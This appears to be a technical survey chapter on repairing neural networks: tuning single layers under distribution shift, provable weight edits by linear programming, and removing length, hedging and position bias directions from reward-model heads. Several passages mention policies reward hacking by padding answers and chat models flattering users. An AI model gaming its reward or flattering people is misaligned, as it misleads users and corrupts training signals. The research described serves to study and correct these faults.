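A classifier that relies on backgrounds fails when the backgrounds stop matching the labels. This is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. In other shifts, the labels keep their meaning but the images change. A camera may blur them, or a model that learned "bear" from black bears and sloth bears may be given a picture of a polar bear. If the change leaves the classes mixed together in h, no new head can separate them, and the repair has to change earlier layers.

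### Tuning one part at a time

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of retraining different parts of a network. They trained an image network on a large dataset, then adapted it to a shift using a small labelled sample of the new data. Most of their networks were ResNets, which consist of three or four blocks of layers followed by a head. They tuned each block, and then the head, with everything else frozen, and compared the results with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every layer.

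Their seven main datasets cover three kinds of shift:

- **Input-level.** CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C add noise, blur, frost and other corruptions to ordinary photographs. The tuning samples had 1,000 and 5,000 images.
- **Feature-level.** Living-17 (kinds of animal) and Entity-30 (broader classes, such as vegetables) keep the same classes but replace their subtypes. The samples had 50 images per class.
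- **Output-level.** The relation between features and labels changes. CIFAR-Flip renumbers ten classes so that label y becomes 9 − y. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the misleading cue stops predicting the label, and the samples had 100 images from each of the four groups.

| Data set | Best part to tune | Accuracy before | Full fine-tuning | Best part alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | First block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | +2.9 |
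| ImageNet-C | First block | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | +0.9 |
| Living-17 | Middle block | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | +0.4 |
| Entity-30 | Middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | +1.9 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Head | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | +7.9 |
| Waterbirds | Head | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | +1.9 |
| CelebA | Head | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | +4.0 |

The difference on Living-17 is too small to mean much, given a standard error of 0.7 points for full fine-tuning. The Waterbirds and CelebA figures are probably worst-group accuracies, although the paper describes them as averages. Even a classifier that used only the cue would average 50% on balanced groups, and the untuned networks scored far below that.

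In CIFAR-Flip, the old representation is as useful as before. Swapping the rows of W, so that class 0 takes the weights of class 9 and so on, restores the original accuracy exactly. Full fine-tuning ended almost 8 points lower, probably because it also changed layers that didn't need changing.

Retraining only the head works much less well when the subtypes change. Lee and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Tuning the third of its four blocks raised accuracy from 65.6% to 86.1%. Full fine-tuning gave 77.3%, and tuning only the last layers gave 72.6%, the smallest gain from tuning any single part.

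### Why the location of the change matters

The paper explains this pattern with a two-layer network that computes

f(x) = v·φ(Bx)

Suppose a network whose first layer has weight matrix B is perfect on the old data, and a corruption turns each input x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. The head then receives the same representation as before and needs no change.

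Tuning only the head, v, may fail. If B leaves its input unchanged, x = (1, 2) has the representation (1, 2). A corruption that reverses all the signs turns x into (−1, −2), which φ maps to (0, 0). The same happens to every input with positive coordinates, so the output is zero for all of them, whatever v is.

Now suppose the inputs stay the same and every correct output is multiplied by t. Multiplying v by t fixes this, but changing B may not. For example, if t = −1 and all the head's weights are positive, the correct outputs are negative, and no choice of B can produce them because φ never outputs a negative number.

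The failures in this argument are not inevitable, because a milder corruption may leave enough information in h for a new head to use. Some corruptions, such as pixelation, have no inverse, so even retraining the first layer cannot fully undo them.

Lee and colleagues also tested the idea on a real network. They added random noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 classifier and then tuned each part in turn. The table gives the resulting accuracies.

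| Part tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Head | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Everything | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Retraining the head repaired only damage to the head itself, and the results were worse the earlier in the network the noise was. Retraining the third block, however, fully compensated for a damaged head. So if tuning an earlier layer fixes a fault, the fault may still have been in the head, and retraining only the head would have fixed it with less computation. If a new head fails despite plenty of suitable data, the problem is almost certainly in the representation.

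Adapting the head also did not help in a test without labels. The test used MEMO, which adjusts a network until its average prediction over altered copies of an image becomes more confident, and let the adjustments accumulate from one image to the next. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adapting the first two layers raised accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5%, while adapting the head left it unchanged. Adapting every layer raised accuracy to 69.7% on these images but reduced it from 46.5% to 1.8% on ImageNet-C.

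### Shifts that nobody designed

The best layer to tune for a real shift isn't known in advance. Lee and colleagues tested CLIP on two such shifts. Camelyon17 contains medical images from hospitals with different equipment and processing. Tuning only the embedding layer, which first turns the image into numbers, gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for full fine-tuning and 90.1% for tuning only the head. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land use, and the new data came from Africa. Tuning only the last three blocks worked best there, with 44.9% accuracy, compared with 38.9% for full fine-tuning and 36.9% for the head.

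These gaps depended partly on the training setup. With a different optimizer (the rule for updating weights), all the choices scored within two points of one another on Camelyon17. A larger CLIP model did about equally well on FMoW when fine-tuning covered the whole network (52.9%), only the last three blocks (52.4%) or only the head (52.3%).

Trying every block is reliable but takes a separate training run for each. Lee and colleagues also tested a shortcut that makes larger updates to layers whose error gradients are large relative to their weights. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but reached only 87.7% on CIFAR-Flip, where tuning the head gave 93.8%. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports less encouraging results for a related rule that picks layers by their gradients on misclassified images. The rule's choice ranked 11th among all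 35 ways to choose three of seven layer groups in a CIFAR-10 network, which is no better than chance. The rule did identify the layers most harmful to retrain.

### When there are no examples of the new data

Developers often have to adapt a model before seeing the unusual inputs it will meet. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They took networks that had learned good general features, trained them on a new task, and tested them on data similar to the new training data and on data from a different source. In one experiment, they trained on sketches of objects and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

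| What they trained | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on different data |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, starting with a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Retraining only the head beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. Three of those gains were 18 to 24 points and account for most of the average advantage, while the other five were 2.5 to 6 points. The two exceptions were new test sets that closely imitate the original data. On one, CIFAR-10.1, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and retraining only the head scored 82.7%.

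Kumar and colleagues attribute the losses from full fine-tuning to feature distortion. In their simplified model, where the earlier layers are also linear, gradient descent changes the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs. The head adapts to these changed features, but inputs in other directions keep their original features.

For example, suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pretrained network supplies one feature, x₁ + x₂, which the head multiplies by v. If x₂ = 0 in every training example, training only the head gives v = 2, which is correct for all inputs.

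If all layers train together from v = 0, the feature becomes ux₁ + x₂, where u starts at 1 and grows along with v. The weight on x₂ never changes, because the training examples give it no gradient. Very small gradient steps keep v² − u² constant, here at −1, so training stops at about u = 1.60 and v = 1.25, where uv = 2. The network now fits the training examples, but it computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. Fitting the head first avoids this, because at v = 2 no error remains to change the features. With imperfect features, some error remains, and the second stage can reduce it with smaller changes.

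Evidence from real networks partly supports this account. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar subtypes by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of new subtypes by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Fitting the head first reduced both movements to about 0.001. Even with early stopping, at a point chosen using the different data, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the head alone.

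The advantage of retraining only the head over full fine-tuning depends on good pretrained features. When Kumar and colleagues used a network with weaker pretraining on Living-17, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the new subtypes, and retraining only the head scored 66%. With the better pretrained network, retraining only the head scored 82.2%, compared with 77.8% for full fine-tuning.

This is consistent with the finding that retraining a middle block works best for Living-17, because Lee and colleagues had 850 labelled images of the new subtypes, which show how the features should change. Without such images, freezing even imperfect features is often safer.

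*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis of head-first training to language models. It finds that fitting the head first also makes the head's weights larger, which further reduces changes to the features. Larger weights can make the model's predicted probabilities less accurate, but rescaling the scores afterwards fixes this.

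Even a well-fitted head can only use the final h, which may not be the best representation for unfamiliar data. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images at many points in 15 vision models, then tested them on corrupted images. As the corruption became more severe, the best point to read from moved to earlier layers, and its advantage over the final layer grew. They chose the best point using test results, so the measured advantage is an upper limit. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) suggests that the last layers transfer less well because they specialize in the original task.

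### Tests on language models

In most of the image experiments, the researchers knew what had changed. The kind of fault that makes a chat model flatter its users is much less clear. The model might not represent whether the user is wrong, or it might represent this but give it too little weight in the answer. A new output layer could help only in the second case. Researchers have begun to test layer choice in language models, but mostly with groups of transformer layers, the large repeated units below the output layer.

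In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided OLMo2 models into five equal groups of layers and tuned different groups with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. On school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-weight model scored 37.5% when they tuned one of the three middle groups, compared with 28% when they tuned all layers. The 1-billion-weight model scored 13.5% when they tuned only the group nearest the output, compared with 19% when they tuned all layers.

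The pattern was similar on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. With a larger model divided into ten groups of layers, accuracy was 47.7% for the fifth group and 38.2% for the last. A repair near the output therefore looks unpromising for such tasks, although these results do not measure the output layer itself.

Results from training on human preferences are less consistent. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 pairs of better and worse responses. With the same number of trainable weights, tuning the middle third of the layers gave a lower error on new pairs than tuning all layers. But when another language model judged the responses, the middle-layer version scored higher for Qwen and the all-layer version scored higher for Llama.

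Chen and colleagues also tuned all the layers, then kept the changes in only one third of the network at a time. The changes in the middle third alone preserved 76.5% of the error reduction for Qwen and 64.5% for Llama. Those in the last third preserved only 29.1% and 12.7%, respectively.

Late layers seem to be the right place to fix a model that answers in the wrong language. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen-3-32B multiple-choice questions in several languages with the instructions in English. The model answered 60.5% correctly, but only 8.35% of its responses were in the intended language. The researchers applied the output layer to intermediate representations and found that the middle layers favoured English and the last layers shifted towards the target language.

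Tuning only the final layers, 3–5% of the weights, raised the share of responses in the right language to over 98% without reducing task accuracy. Full fine-tuning did about as well. As in CIFAR-Flip, the model could already do the task but expressed the answer wrongly. However, the repair changed several transformer layers, so it does not show that a new output layer alone would have been enough.

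## Patching individual wrong outputs with a guaranteed weight change

Retraining a layer usually improves accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer on any particular input. For some failures, engineers need that guarantee. If a collision-avoidance network turns an aircraft towards another one, they will want to be certain that the corrected network does not. Provable repair solves an optimization problem to find the smallest weight change that gives the correct output for every input on a list.

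### A linear program

Let h₁, …, h_n be the representations of the listed inputs, and let y be the right class for input i. If Δ is the change to the head's weights, the problem is

minimize the size of Δ

subject to (w_y + Δ_y − w_j − Δ_j)·h_i ≥ m for every listed input i and every wrong class j

where m is a positive margin by which the right class has to win. The frozen layers have already fixed each h_i, so the constraints only multiply the unknowns by known numbers and add them up. That makes every constraint linear. An unknown weight in an earlier layer passes through nonlinear functions on its way to the output, and finding a guaranteed repair there is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

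Finding the smallest Δ is a linear program if its size is measured by the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm) or the largest single change (the L∞ norm). Standard software solves linear programs in polynomial time. Minimizing the ordinary length of Δ gives a quadratic program with the same constraints. When no repair exists, the solver can prove it by combining the constraints into a contradiction. For example, suppose a head with no bias should score both (1, −2) and (−2, 4) at 0.5 or more. Twice the first score plus the second is zero for any weights, but the constraints require it to be at least 1.5.

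### A patch that breaks something else

A head with weights w = (1, 1) and no bias scores the input h = (1, −2) at −1, but the score should be at least 0.5. The shortest weight change that achieves this is (0.3, −0.6), which has length 0.67. The table shows how this change affects the scores of two other inputs, (−0.9, 1.2) and (1, 1), which were both positive before.

| Repair | New weights | Length of change | Score of (1, −2) | Score of (−0.9, 1.2) | Score of (1, 1) |
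|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| First input only | (1.3, 0.4) | 0.67 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.7 |
| First two inputs | (−2.67, −1.58) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4.25 |
| First two inputs, bias allowed | (1.08, 0.64), bias 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.43 |

The first patch turns the score of (−0.9, 1.2) from positive to negative. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 on both inputs makes the weight change almost seven times as long, because the two representations point in nearly opposite directions and most changes that raise one score lower the other. The new weights differ so much from the original ones that (1, 1), which neither constraint covers, gets a strongly negative score.

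The repair is much smaller if the solver can also change the bias, but a higher bias raises the score of every input. For example, the score of the input (−0.5, 0) rises from −0.5 to 0.16. If that score should have stayed negative, the patch has introduced a new error.

### Erasing watermarks from a digit classifier

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, measured this kind of damage on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its head has 150 inputs and 1,500 weights. The network had also learned arbitrary labels for 100 unusual images, which serve as a watermark that a vendor can use to prove ownership of a copied network. The researchers looked for the smallest change to the head that would alter these labels, which is mathematically the same as repairing them.

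With the L∞ norm, a linear-programming solver found changes that removed any number of watermarks, up to all 100. But the network's accuracy on ordinary digits collapsed:

| Watermarks removed | Average accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 25 | 9% |
| 100 | 5% |

The constraints covered only the watermarks, so only the small size of the change protected the ordinary digits. The labels were also arbitrary, so there was no general rule for the new weights to fit. These results are therefore close to a worst case for patching.

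They also show that the "smallest" change need not be the least harmful. For one watermark, the L∞ solution changed almost every weight a little, while the L1 solution changed a single weight a lot. When each of the 100 watermarks was removed separately, the L1 norm left a higher average accuracy (94%) than the L∞ norm, but its worst case was 56%, compared with 86% for L∞.

Editing only the head can also require a larger change than editing several layers. In a toy example from *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021), correcting one output takes a total change of 2.21 if only the head can change, but 2.11 if two layers can.

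### Earlier layers and whole regions

Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) showed how to use linear programming on earlier layers too. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. A weight feeding such a unit affects both whether the unit is on and how large its output is when on.

A unit that computes ReLU(ux − 1) with u = 1 outputs 0 at x = 0.5, and raising u has no effect there until u passes 2, when the unit switches on. This switching makes it hard to find a weight change that is guaranteed to correct an output. Sotoudeh and Thakur remove it by keeping two copies of the network. The first stays frozen and determines which units are on. The second computes the values, and only its weights change. At x = 2 the unit is on in the first copy, so its output is 2u − 1 for every u. At x = 0.5 it is off, so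 its output is 0 for every u. The network's output is then exactly linear in the weights of any one layer of the second copy, so a linear program can repair that layer.

The drawback is that the resulting network has an unusual architecture and does some of its computation twice. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a method that keeps the original architecture. A proof that no repair exists is also weaker for an earlier layer, because it covers only edits that leave every unit's on-off state unchanged. Ordinary training might still succeed by switching units on or off. Editing the head has neither drawback, since no units come after it.

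The same idea extends the guarantee from single inputs to regions containing infinitely many. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces, and within each piece its output is a linear function of the input. If the output stays within linear limits at the corners of a piece, it stays within them everywhere in the piece, so the repair only has to enforce them at the corners.

In the paper's example, a network with one input should give an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The network's graph bends at 1, so it is enough to constrain the outputs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The original outputs there are −0.5, −1 and −1. Changing one weight by 0.2 makes them −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which also brings all the outputs in between within the limits. Edits to the final linear layer can repair whole regions like this without a second copy of the network because they never move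 the bends.

### How well the repairs worked

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on three networks:

- SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, which they cut down to nine classes. It was right on 93.6% of ordinary photographs but only 18.6% of 752 photographs known to fool such networks.
- A digit classifier with 88,010 weights, which scored 96.5% on clean images and 19.5% on foggy ones. Each listed region was the line from a clean image to its foggy version, so it contained every intermediate amount of fog.
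- A network with 13,350 weights from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The network broke a safety rule about which turns to advise. The listed regions were ten flat, two-dimensional slices through its five-dimensional input space.

| Network | Layer edited | Accuracy on similar, unlisted failures | Accuracy lost on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, 752 photographs | Best layer | Not measured | 5.3 points |
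| SqueezeNet, 752 photographs | Worst layer | Not measured | 58.8 points |
| Digits, 100 lines | Last | 19.5% → 65.5% | 5.9 points |
| Digits, 100 lines | Second to last | 19.5% → 62.4% | 2.4 points |
| ACAS Xu, 10 slices | Last | 0% → 94.7% | None |

Every repair in the table fixed all its listed cases. With up to 400 photographs, the solver could repair SqueezeNet at any of ten layers. With all 752, it succeeded at seven, ran out of time at one, and proved that the other two had no repair. Editing later layers consistently did less damage. Fine-tuning the whole network until it got all 752 right lowered accuracy by 13 to 15 points, compared with 5.3 for editing the best single layer. The researchers picked that layer using the same 500 or so images on which they measured the loss, so the 5.3 may be slightly too low.

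Fine-tuning sometimes produced a better network than the guaranteed edit. On the foggy digits, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings reached 79.5% and lost 3.2 points on clean images, both better than editing the last layer. With other settings, it lost 31 points or more. Fog also changes the input, and retraining early layers worked best for input changes in the experiments on distribution shifts. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not try editing the first layer here because the linear program would have had too many unknowns.

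The ACAS Xu repair took 21 seconds and broke none of the 5,466 test points that the network had handled correctly. The slices probably explain much of this success. They produced over 150,000 corner points, and the original network was wrong on only three points in an equally large random sample from the slices. Almost all the constraints therefore preserved answers that were already right, whereas the watermark experiment had no such constraints.

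Goldberger and colleagues had earlier tried to make an ACAS Xu network obey its safety rule everywhere. They repaired one violation, used a verification program to find another, added it to the list and repeated the process. After several days, they stopped the program while it was still checking the third repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair is much faster but covers less, since ten slices are only a tiny part of a five-dimensional region.

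In *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue that changing the last layer is "often too late" and cite the ACAS Xu difficulties as evidence. They split the input region into parts, adjust the units that contribute most to the violation in each part, and add gates that send each input to the right version of the network. This succeeded on 98% of their ACAS Xu repair tasks. Yet in Sotoudeh and Thakur's test, the linear program could repair only the last layer. It may have failed on earlier layers because it could not switch units on or off, so the result does not show that the fault was in the last layer.

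### Larger models

*Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) later applied guaranteed repair to much larger classifiers, editing only the last layer to repair thousands of images at once. It reports that accuracy on other images drops very little for vision transformers, but more for older designs such as ResNet and VGG. Whether a head patch is safe therefore depends on the representation the head receives. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes three variants of the method. One solves a linear program, another fine-tunes the head until it classifies every listed image correctly, and the third fine-tunes briefly and then uses the linear program to fix the remaining errors.

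To repair whole regions of inputs, Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, replace the exact problem with a linear program that computes safe bounds on the outputs. They used it to make image classifiers and versions of BERT, which has about 110 million weights, give the same answer for every input close to a given one. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* uses similar bounds to encourage consistent outputs for inputs near one that received a biased decision.

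In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT after attackers had reworded sentences to fool them. They argue that a two-class head on these models has too few weights (2 × 768), so they edit the 768 × 768 layer before it. Because a nonlinear function follows that layer, they solve a linear approximation, update the weights and repeat, then check the result on the real network.

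| Task and model | Listed failures | Unlisted attacks, before → after | Ordinary accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 108 | 22.3% → 69.0% | 98.2% → 91.4% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 105 | 23.2% → 64.7% | 98.5% → 92.7% |
| Entailment, DistilBERT | 47 | 37.4% → 44.1% | 99.2% → 83.8% |
| Entailment, BERT | 50 | 39.3% → 47.9% | 99.0% → 86.2% |

The method fixed all the listed failures and kept every correct answer on a second list of 800 ordinary sentences for sentiment and 200 examples for entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). But accuracy fell 6 to 15 points on other ordinary text, and the edited model still did worse than guessing on unlisted entailment attacks. Without the second list, accuracy on ordinary text fell to almost zero.

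The evidence against editing only the head is weaker for entailment than for sentiment. The entailment lists contain at most 250 cases, and a head with 768 inputs can generally fit that many. The main comparisons are with gradient training, so they do not measure how much damage a guaranteed head repair would have done.

### Failures that nobody listed

A pointwise guarantee covers exactly the inputs on the list. Cropping a listed photograph differently produces a new input with a different h, to which the guarantee does not apply. The improvements on unlisted failures, from under 7 points for entailment on DistilBERT to almost 95 for ACAS Xu, were measured on particular test sets, and the linear program does not guarantee them.

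*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves that no deterministic procedure that only queries a network at finitely many inputs can certify that an edit has removed a behaviour from a whole region. The proof uses three ReLU units to build a narrow spike between the tested points. In one demonstration, a grid of 40,401 tests did not detect the behaviour, but a solver with access to the weights found it in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart. Three small, conventionally trained networks had similar regions that testing missed, each covering less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. The proof does not cover randomized testing, which could show that a large surviving region is unlikely.

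Region guarantees rule out such gaps, but Uddin and colleagues could establish theirs only for small networks, the most complex being a small transformer. Such guarantees also require a definition of the unwanted behaviour that a program can check. An aircraft's safety rule can be written as inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs, but nobody has an equally exact definition of flattery.

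## Removing one direction of bias from a reward model

People can often recognise a bad habit that they cannot define exactly enough for a linear program. They can instead collect pairs of responses that differ, as far as possible, only in that habit, and treat the average difference between their representations as a direction to remove. Fein and colleagues tested this on five open reward models. Four are recent and mostly strong: Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and AllenAI-Llama-8B. Their names give the developer, the underlying language model and the number of weights in billions. The fifth, DeBERTa, is older and much weaker.

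A policy trained on a reward model's scores learns to exploit the model's biases, which researchers call reward hacking. If long answers get higher scores, the policy learns to pad its answers.

### From contrast pairs to a new head

The method runs each response through the frozen model and records h at the last token. It then averages h over the responses that have the property, subtracts the average over those that lack it, and scales the result to length 1:

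p = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖

This is a difference-of-means probe. The choice of pairs determines what p contains.

| Bias | Responses with the property | Responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A correct solution to a maths problem, expanded with extra explanation | The same solution before expansion |
| Hedging | An answer that begins "I'm not entirely sure" | The same answer, stated directly |
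| Position | An answer that the question lists in one place, such as option A | An answer that the question lists elsewhere |
| Agreement | The answer that the user suggested | Some other answer |

The last step removes the component of h along p, at full strength (α = 1) in all but one test. This is equivalent to replacing the head's weights w with w − α(w·p)p, so a developer can save the new weights once and run the model as before.

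Full projection gives the two sets of examples exactly the same average score, because the new weights are perpendicular to the difference between the averages. It also prevents other linear heads from detecting the property. *LEACE* (2023) shows that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, by the usual measures of error, if and only if the groups have equal average representations. But individual pairs can still get different scores, and the guarantee covers only the examples used to compute p.

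### Length

The length test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A language model solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores solutions only on correctness should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether it uses the original or the expanded version.

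| Reward model | Short correct solution preferred, before → after | Long correct solution preferred, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, and it looked accurate on long solutions only because it favours length. The edit removed that preference but could not make DeBERTa better at maths. The four recent models favoured shorter solutions, probably because their developers overcorrected when trying to train out a preference for length. The edit closed most of the gap for three of them and about a quarter of it for Skywork-Llama-8B.

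Fein and colleagues then removed the same direction when scoring RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses to much more varied prompts. Although the direction was computed from maths solutions, removing it cut DeBERTa's rank correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067. The correlation rose in the other four models, but only AllenAI-Llama-8B's change, from 0.369 to 0.441, was statistically significant. The researchers expected small rises because the edit removes a penalty on length. But these models already gave longer responses higher scores on RewardBench2, so their penalty on long maths solutions did not apply generally. Longer responses may also deserve higher scores, so the correlation alone is not enough to judge whether the edit helped.

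Picking the best of several responses is closer to how developers use a reward model. A small language model wrote 64 solutions to each of 807 GSM8K problems, and each reward model chose one solution per problem. Removing the length direction raised the average accuracy of the choices from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the average of the other four stayed at 69.4%. Those four models had little length bias to remove, since the correlation between score and length among solutions to the same problem was between -0.03 and 0.03 for each.

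An earlier method fits one length correction across all prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, it reduced the correlation between score and length over the pooled responses from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation was 0.116, slightly above the 0.10 of the unedited models. Projection reduced this within-prompt average to 0.04. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-64 selection, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

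For AlpacaEval, the researchers computed new directions from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. After an adjustment for length, the edited models' choices beat the originals' 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four models, but only 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The edit may have hurt that model because long and short responses to an open-ended prompt can differ in quality as well as length.

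### Hedging and position

Adding an expression of doubt to the start of a correct answer made the reward models much less likely to prefer it to a plainly stated wrong answer. This penalty for hedging averaged 22.6 percentage points. After projection, it was between −3.6 and 1.8 points for every model.

A reward model should still prefer a direct answer when the answer is right. On questions they could answer, the four recent models chose the direct version of a correct answer 85% to 100% of the time before the edit and 56% to 77% of the time afterwards, so the edit also weakened a justified preference. On questions they got wrong, the edited models mostly preferred the hedged version, although two did not on maths problems. The edited models' preference therefore varies partly with whether they can answer the question, which a constant penalty on hedging had obscured.

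This effect also appeared on RewardBench2. In the 257 cases where the edit changed which response a model preferred, another language model rated the uncertainty of each response from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, and the originally preferred ones averaged 2.40.

Position bias means scoring an answer differently depending on where the question lists it. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. Skywork-Qwen-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B also improved significantly on at least two of the four multiple-choice test sets, but by only 1 to 3 points. The other two models barely changed. (These are the models that improve in the paper's results table; its text names a partly different set.)

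### Effects on other judgments

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, while removing the hedging direction left it at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the edits do not significantly harm the models, but they count any loss smaller than 5 points as acceptable, and about 5 points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The largest losses from the length edit were 2.2 points for DeBERTa, which started at 26.4%, and 1.9 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

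Accuracy measures only which response scores highest, but an edit can also change the size of the score differences. Removing the hedging direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B raised its accuracy from 85.4% to 86.0% but reduced the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses from 10.68 to 7.64. The smaller gap makes no difference when a developer just picks the highest-scoring response. However, reinforcement learning usually also penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, and smaller score differences make that penalty relatively stronger.

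Removing the position, length, hedging and confidence directions together left average accuracy at 69.3%. *HARVE* (2026) and *BiasReducer* (2026) also edit the reward head to counter several biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can push training towards a correlated one.

### When the direction contains quality

Suppose h has two coordinates, quality and length, and the head is w = (0.8, 0.6). If the contrast pairs isolate length perfectly, p = (0, 1) and full projection leaves (0.8, 0), the ideal repair.

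Now suppose the long examples were also better, so that p = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·p = 0.96, and full projection gives

w′ = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.224, −0.168)

The new head puts 72% less weight on quality and now penalizes length. The table shows other strengths, along with the score advantage of a response that is 1 unit better and 2 units longer.

| Strength α | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Advantage of the better, longer response |
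|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.512 | 0.216 | 0.944 |
| 0.78 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.224 | −0.168 | −0.112 |
| 1.5 | −0.064 | −0.552 | −1.168 |

At full strength, the head ranks the better response below the worse one. At about α = 0.78, the weight on length is zero and the head ranks by quality alone, even though the direction is wrong. With only two coordinates, some α always removes the weight on length. In a real model, a wrong direction also disturbs the weights on many other features, and no single α can correct them all.

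The overlap is hard to avoid. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) studies probes trained as classifiers rather than computed by subtracting one average from another. It proves that such a probe can pick up features of the main task that correlate with the unwanted property, even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Projecting out the probe's direction then damages the main task, and can make a classifier that ignored gender start using it.

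One remedy is to use better pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about two-valued labels that explains why. Applied to reward models, it means that if long responses are good more often than short ones, a linear score that still tracks quality cannot give long and short responses equal averages both overall and among equally good responses. To make the overall averages equal, the score would have to penalize length enough to cancel the advantage that long responses get from being better.

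He and colleagues therefore remove the average difference within each task group. They tested this on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, where the task was to diagnose a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube. Their method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost through ordinary removal. The maths pairs for length follow the same principle, since both solutions in each pair are correct.

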